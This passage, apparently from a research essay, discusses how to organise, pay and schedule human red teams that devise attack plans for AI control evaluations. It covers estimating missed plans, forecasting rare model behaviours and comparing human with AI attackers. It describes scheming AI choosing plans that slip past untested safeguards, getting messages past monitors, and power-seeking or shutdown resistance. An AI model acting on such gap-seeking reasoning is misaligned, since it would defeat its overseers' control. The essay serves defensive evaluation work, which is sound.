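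The number of rewarded bugs grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many people had about 2.14 times as many bugs. Among the more productive people in a programme, only about a third of those who found more than 10 bugs found more than 20. Maillart and colleagues concluded that each person has a particular set of skills and soon runs out of bugs those skills can find. They advised programmes to focus on recruiting new people instead of keeping past performers. They also criticised Uber's plan to use its programme to identify security experts to hire, because it treats researchers as interchangeable when they find different bugs.

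The figures don't show that the advice is right, though it may be. If similar people search independently for a fixed set of flaws, each new person adds fewer new finds than the one before, so doubling the number of people can at most double the number of distinct flaws found. Something else must explain the 2.14. For example, large or frequently updated products may attract more researchers and also contain more bugs.

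People may also have stopped because they moved to newer programmes. Maillart and colleagues found that existing programmes received fewer reports when new ones opened, presumably because the new ones still had easy bugs. Members of a red team on a two-week contract can't switch like this, so they may keep finding plans for longer than bounty hunters do. The study had no data on hours worked, so it couldn't directly compare adding people with having the same people work longer. A red team could collect that data by recording when each member thought of each plan.

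### Learning from attempts that failed

The methods described so far use only the plans that people found. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also uses failures. A query that fails once may still work one time in ten thousand, because a language model's answers vary. The researchers call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*. They wanted to use a small test to predict the highest elicitation probability among a far larger number of queries.

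They fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extended it. On this curve, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *p* by the same factor, where *p* is the probability that the most effective query works. Suppose the best of 10 queries works one time in a million and the best of 100 works one time in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of *p* has gone from −6 to −4, so the factor is two thirds. Even if nothing went wrong in the test, a tester could predict that the best of 1,000 queries would work about 0.2% of the time, the best of 10,000 about 1.7%, and the best of 100,000 about 6.5%.

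Across the experiments on requests for harmful information, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time. This was 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. In multiple-choice tests of whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown, forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average.

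The forecasts can also help testers choose between attackers. Jones and colleagues used them to predict whether a cheaper or a more expensive model would find the more effective query on the same budget. Their predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the true probabilities differed more than a hundredfold, they were right 79% of the time.

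This works only if the later queries come from the same source as the test queries, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also notes. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model's responses, as a scheming AI probably would. Testers can rarely measure an escape plan's chance of success, and they can't run the same elaborate plan ten thousand times. The method seems better suited to single steps, such as getting a given kind of message past a monitor, than to whole plans.

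### How much depends on the judges

Chao2's estimate depends heavily on which plans are counted as the same. Suppose a second judge looks at the 22 plans that appeared on only one list and decides that 12 of them are six ideas, each worded differently by two people. There are now 34 distinct plans, with 10 on one list and 14 on two. The estimated total drops from 64 to 37, and the estimated number of missing plans drops from 24 to 3.

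Briand and colleagues had two people merge duplicate defects before running any estimates. In one of Theodoro's tests, the 95% range contained the true value about 95% of the time when records were linked by exact labels, but only 40% of the time when they were linked by what they described. Attack plans have no exact labels, so a tester's best option is probably to have judges sort the plans without knowing who wrote them, and then to report the estimate under both a strict and a loose definition of "the same".

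### Plans that hardly anyone would think of

The minimum from Chao2 can also be far below the true number of missing plans. Suppose that, besides the ordinary plans, there are 100 obscure ones, and each person has only a 1% chance of finding any given one. Five people would miss about 95 of them. Nearly all of the five or so that they did find would each appear on only one list, so the tester couldn't tell them apart from ordinary plans that only one person found. If 5 of the 22 plans that appear on only one list were obscure, about 110 plans would be missing in total, but the tester would still calculate 24 from the same counts of 22 and 8.

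Successes rose steadily in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, but many of them may have been variations on one attack, so the rise can't rule out a long tail like this either.

Every estimate also covers only what more searching of the same kind would find. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) define their target as the code within a fuzzer's search space, since a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it never reaches. The equivalent for a red team is the set of plans that people like its members could think of in the time they have. An AI that can read an entire codebase in an afternoon, or keep track of hundreds of small details at once, may be able to devise plans that no person would list. Those plans add nothing to the counts of 22 and 8, so no formula based on those counts can include them.

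### When a gap matters

The harm from a plan that testers missed depends on how the AI chooses its plan. Suppose there are 50 equally good plans, and the developer has tested and blocked 45 of them. An AI that picks at random will choose one of the five unblocked plans 10% of the time, while an AI that knows which plans the developer tested will choose one of those five every time.

| Tested plans the AI knows about and avoids | Chance that its choice hits a gap |
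|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 25 | 20% |
| 40 | 50% |
| 45 | 100% |

Each extra plan the developer covers reduces the risk from a blind AI by two percentage points, but covering 49 plans instead of 45 doesn't reduce the risk from a fully informed one. So keeping the test results away from the AI, including out of its training data, may protect the developer more than finding a few more plans.

An AI that knew nothing about the tests still wouldn't choose entirely at random. If it thought like the five attackers, it would tend to choose plans that most of them listed, which the developer has already covered. In the example with 64 plans, a random choice would be one of the 24 that the attackers missed 38% of the time, while an idea from a sixth, similar person's list would be new about 31% of the time. The less an AI thinks like the people who tested it, the less the 31% figure applies.

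## How should human attackers be organised when an AI's safeguards are tested?

Testers in a control evaluation are looking for the worst case. Suppose they write ten attack plans, nine of which would succeed 5% of the time and one 40% of the time. The average is 8.5%, but a scheming AI that could tell which plan was strongest would choose that one. A developer should therefore organise testers to find the strongest plan, even if that makes the average plan worse.

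The testers also have to turn that plan into an attack policy that the AI can follow. If the AI keeps failing to carry out a good plan, weak safeguards will look strong. So the testers have to spend some of the budget on finding plans, which people mostly do better alone, and some on developing a few of them, which teams probably do better.

### How red teams work now

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and three public events to describe how organisations usually test generative AI. The organisations gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to provoke bad behaviour, and analyse the results. These steps don't specify whether the thinkers should see each other's ideas.

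Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed red teamers in China, 15 of them in the formal study. Most of the teams had four to 15 members, though one had 50. At a social media company, four colleagues each monitored a different list of banned words, and they discussed only those words. At another company, the team met every day to decide who would attack which part of the product. Both arrangements reduce duplication, but they also leave one person to think of all the attacks in each area.

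Several of the problems they described had little to do with creativity. Eleven interviewees said that testing began only after developers had finished the software, when fixing a deep flaw would be expensive. One recalled a boss hinting, on the fifth day of a test, that the red team should let the defenders win. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. The interviewees mostly tested for harmful content, and more than half had under a year's experience, so control evaluations may go better. But changing how testers are organised won't help much if their managers don't want them to succeed.

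Testers can also start from attacks that other people have written. Of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), some created red-teaming datasets and some reused existing ones. Reuse saves work, but testers who begin that way see other people's ideas before they come up with their own.

### A contest with and without secrecy

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested when people should start sharing their work. They randomly assigned 733 people to three groups for a two-week contest to write a program that analyses gene sequences. The first group could not see each other's code, the second could read every submission as soon as it was made, and the third kept submissions secret for a week and then opened them all. Three experts classified the programs by which of ten techniques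 they combined.

| | Secret throughout | Secret, then open | Open throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

A week of secrecy followed by a week of sharing kept nearly all the variety and produced a better program than secrecy throughout. However, the group that shared from the start produced the best program, which weakens the case for having testers begin apart.

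This is probably because the contest scored every submission automatically, so people could see at once which approach to copy. Attackers rarely have such a score for a whole plan. If they can get one, perhaps by running a step hundreds of times on a copy of the system, they should probably share sooner. The contest also tried each arrangement only once, and Boudreau and Lakhani warn against assuming that openness would produce better work elsewhere.

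Secrecy may also have helped variety less than the table suggests. All three groups produced just under 0.6 approaches per participant, so much of the difference could come from more people entering under secrecy. Members of a paid red team can't drop out so easily. Still, people in the open group tried an average of 1.67 approaches each, compared with 1.96 under secrecy, so reading each other's code probably narrowed the search somewhat.

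### Twelve testers over two weeks

For most control evaluations, the best order is probably to have attackers work separately, merge their plans into one list, use small teams, and then bring in people who have never seen the list. Some evidence supports each step, but the evidence on their order is thin. Ahn and Park (2026) conclude in *Solo Thinking Still Essential* that few studies compare individual-then-group sessions with the reverse, and that their results are mixed.

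With twelve testers and ten working days, the schedule could look like this:

| Days | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Nine testers, apart | Write down plans and useful fragments |
| 5 | The same nine, apart | Read the merged list, add to it and rate the plans privately |
| 6–8 | The same nine, in three teams | Combine, test and develop plans |
| 6–8 | Three newcomers, apart | Write plans without seeing the list |
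| 9–10 | Everyone, in three teams of four | Finish the strongest plans and prepare them for the evaluation |

Everyone first gets the same briefing on how the safeguards work, what the AI wants, what it knows and what it loses if the overseers catch it. The briefing contains no example attacks, because examples could fix everyone on the same idea. Ahn and Park report that innovative companies tend to have people think alone first, except when they lack basic information.

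The nine testers then work separately, because starting alone led to more and better ideas in the product experiment by Girotra and colleagues. They should hand in fragments as well as finished plans. In the earlier example of a plan that needs three pieces of knowledge, one person would rarely have all three, but nine people's notes would contain them 88% of the time.

Judges who write no plans collect the entries each evening, remove the names and merge duplicates. On day 5 the testers rate the merged list in private, before any senior colleague gives an opinion. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers behind the product experiment, told MIT Sloan Management Review that people in groups tend to agree with the boss. In that experiment, the correlation between a group's ranking of its own ideas and the outside panels' scores was below 0.1 for teams and between 0.16 and 0.18 for groups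 whose members had first worked alone. Even the higher correlations are weak, so the teams should use the ratings to decide which plans to look at first, but should not discard plans because they rated low.

Three people per team seems enough, since larger groups did no better in the code-breaking experiments. Each team should have a mix of skills. It should also take a few kinds of plan from the list, because research described in The Psychologist suggests that interaction suits exploring a few categories in depth. Team members could work apart in the mornings and meet in the afternoons. People in the route-finding experiment by Bernstein and colleagues did well with this sort of intermittent contact. In the dissertation *Hybrid Brainwriting*, people who started alone and then alternated between group and solo work produced more ideas than people who worked alone throughout.

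The three newcomers are there to find plans that the first nine all missed, in line with the advice of Maillart and colleagues to keep bringing new people into bug bounty programmes. They also help show whether the list is as complete as it looks. If the nine separate lists imply that another person would add about three new plans, but each newcomer adds ten, the nine probably share a blind spot. For a fair comparison, the judges should use only what the nine had written by the end of day 3, since the newcomers also get three days.

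Holding three people back reduces coverage very little. If each tester has a 10% chance of finding a particular plan, nine testers have a 61% chance of finding it between them, and the three who join in the second week raise that to 72%. The main drawback is that the teams have only two days to develop anything the newcomers find.

The first nine attackers should include people who have built safeguards, because the contest over secret strings gave slight evidence that experience of building defences helps attackers. The newcomers who join later should come from outside the developer. One of the researchers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed thought that testers who know how developers trained a model look for flaws along the same lines and become less creative.

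Each newcomer joins a team for the last two days. The testers should prepare several plans for the evaluation, including at least one bold plan that only a minority favoured, because a majority vote would tend to remove it. The schedule uses 105 of the 120 available person-days, since the newcomers work only in the second week. The other 15 can be used for judging.

### What one big team or twelve loners would miss

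There is a strong theoretical case for a single team of twelve. In the three-piece example, twelve people who shared everything they knew would have all three pieces 96% of the time, while twelve who never met would include someone with all three only 28% of the time. Girotra and colleagues also discuss a study of patents in which inventors who collaborated had fewer bad ideas and more very good ones than lone inventors, though the study compares several people's work with one person's.

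But a team of twelve is unlikely to share everything. In an hour's meeting each member gets five minutes to speak, and the groups choosing a student president mostly failed to use facts that only some members had. Such a team would probably settle early on a few familiar approaches and develop them well. It would tend to miss bold plans that most members disliked and plans that depend on an odd fact known to one quiet member.

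Twelve people who never meet would probably list more kinds of plan than the big team. They would miss plans that need several specialists, and many of their good plans would stay rough because nobody would have helped them when they got stuck. This arrangement is certainly the easiest to run, and it may be the best if a single clever idea could defeat the safeguards.

The staged design also has gaps. It gives the first nine only four days to search before they see each other's work, and it could miss a plan that takes a team two weeks to develop. A team may also never learn a fact it needs because nobody thought it worth writing down in the first week.

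### Paying for new plans

A red team needs a payment rule that pays nothing for the twentieth version of a plan. Some jailbreak contests instead rewarded people for reusing one attack.

One option is to have testers work separately and pay them a daily fee, plus a fixed bonus for each workable plan, split equally among everyone who submitted it. If the bonus is $600, a tester who is the only one to find a plan gets $600, while six who find the same plan get $100 each. Judges merge variants of a plan before the bonus is split, so testers earn nothing by rewording one. The judges also decide which plans are workable, since testers would otherwise profit from plans that are unusual only because they wouldn't work.

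Splitting the bonus also discourages testers from racing to report the obvious plans, which is their best strategy if only the first person to report a plan is paid. Maillart and colleagues describe a proposed auction in which the reward for a bug rises until somebody reports it, to compensate for the growing difficulty of the search. In the programmes they studied, the chance of finding another bug fell faster than the reward rose, which gave people a reason to leave for newer programmes. Like the auction, a split bonus pays more for plans that are harder to find, but it gives testers no reason to withhold a plan until the reward rises.

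Once the testers form teams, a bonus for individual discoveries would encourage them to hide their findings from each other. Boudreau and Lakhani dealt with this in their open group by giving half the prize money to the best final programs and half to the people whose earlier work those programs had used. The winners named their sources and estimated how much each had contributed, which cost them nothing. Teams of attackers could use the same rule. They may still put in less effort, though, as people in the open group reported working 10 hours on average, compared with 14 under secrecy.

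Managers need the right incentives too. The head of the red team should report to someone whose success doesn't depend on the release date, and that person should see the results before the product's managers do. Otherwise testers can feel pressure to let the defenders win, even if they earn every available bonus.

### Records and results

For each plan, the organisers should record who proposed it, when, and which other ideas that person had already seen. This is practical even with hundreds of people. Boudreau and Lakhani's contest site logged the author and time of every submission and each time someone opened another person's code. In the open group, 30 of the 33 people who submitted programs looked at others' work, opening an average of 34 programs each.

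These records can help show where an idea came from, which the final lists alone couldn't do for plan J in the opening example. If a team of testers produces a plan that appears on none of its members' earlier lists, the plan is more likely to have come from their conversation, but a member could also have thought of it on their own in the several days since making those lists.

The log should also cover AI assistants. If all nine testers ask the same model for suggestions on the first morning, their lists are no longer independent, even if they never speak to each other. One red teamer interviewed by Ren and colleagues used ChatGPT to turn one piece of misinformation into many variants, and the whole team adopted the method. This method is useful for testing a known weakness at scale, but it can make a list much longer without adding a new kind of attack. Testers could write down their own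 ideas for a day before opening an assistant.

Organisers should also keep the plans that teams reject and record why they rejected them. A plan that fails because of one monitoring rule is worth trying again if the developer changes that rule.

The final report should give separate results for the best individual, the average individual and the pooled individuals, and then show what the teams and newcomers added. The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. In the gene-sequence contest, the open group had the worst median score but the best top score. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, which arrangement did best also depended on whether the average or the best routes were compared.

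The best individual's result indicates what one talented attacker could do, and comparing it with the pooled result shows how much that person missed. The average mainly helps in deciding how many testers to hire next time.

### Cost, scarce experts and secrecy

Red teams are expensive, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out, and companies increasingly outsource the work, often overseas. If a skilled tester or judge costs $1,500 a day, the twelve-tester exercise costs $180,000. A developer with a third of that budget could have three people work separately for a few days and then as a team, with a fourth person joining late. This would keep the steps of the full exercise in order, but with only three lists, estimates of how many plans were missed would be very rough.

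Finding twelve skilled attackers may be harder than paying them. On the three hardest models in Gray Swan's 2025 challenge, the same four people won every bounty. Girotra and colleagues also found large differences between individuals, and suggest that if those differences last, organisers should screen people first and use only the best. A developer with only two or three experts should have them write their plans separately and then put them in different teams. Filling the remaining places with weak attackers for variety may achieve little, so it could be better to run a smaller exercise and bring in a specialist for a day when a team gets stuck.

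Secrecy is a more serious objection, because a merged list of working attacks would be dangerous if it leaked. If each person who reads it has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 3% with three readers and 11% with twelve. Giving each team only its own part of the list reduces the damage from a leak, but also prevents teams from combining ideas across parts. A developer that can't let outsiders in could recruit newcomers from a distant part of the company. They would probably share more of the company's assumptions than outsiders would, but fewer than the people who built the safeguards do.

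### Would the money be better spent on AI attackers?

At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts on the Zero Energy network, $180,000 would buy more than a thousand runs. The comparison is loose because those runs didn't have to evade active overseers, but it is still a strong argument for automation. In the formal study by Ren and colleagues, 11 of the 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Those tools were much weaker than today's.

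Human attackers are still worth paying if they find plans that AI attackers miss. A thousand runs of one model may all miss the same plans, and even the best agent in the 2026 university contest benefited from a person's hints. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a failure. After the 2024 DEF CON convention, CSET reported that software helped with the tedious repetition of each prompt but couldn't identify which flaws testers should look for. Judges there worked all weekend to assess every report by hand. Automated attackers could make that job much bigger, because thousands of plans take little effort to write but a great deal to check.

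AI attackers can run separately during the first four days of the human attackers' schedule. On the evening of day 4, the judges can merge the two sets of plans, keeping a hidden record of each plan's source. The developer can then compare what each source adds for the money. Three newcomers working for three days cost $13,500 at the rate above. If they add nine workable plans that no other attacker had, each plan costs $1,500. If spending the same sum on further AI runs would add only three, the newcomers are better value. That could change with the next model, so the developer should repeat the comparison at each evaluation.
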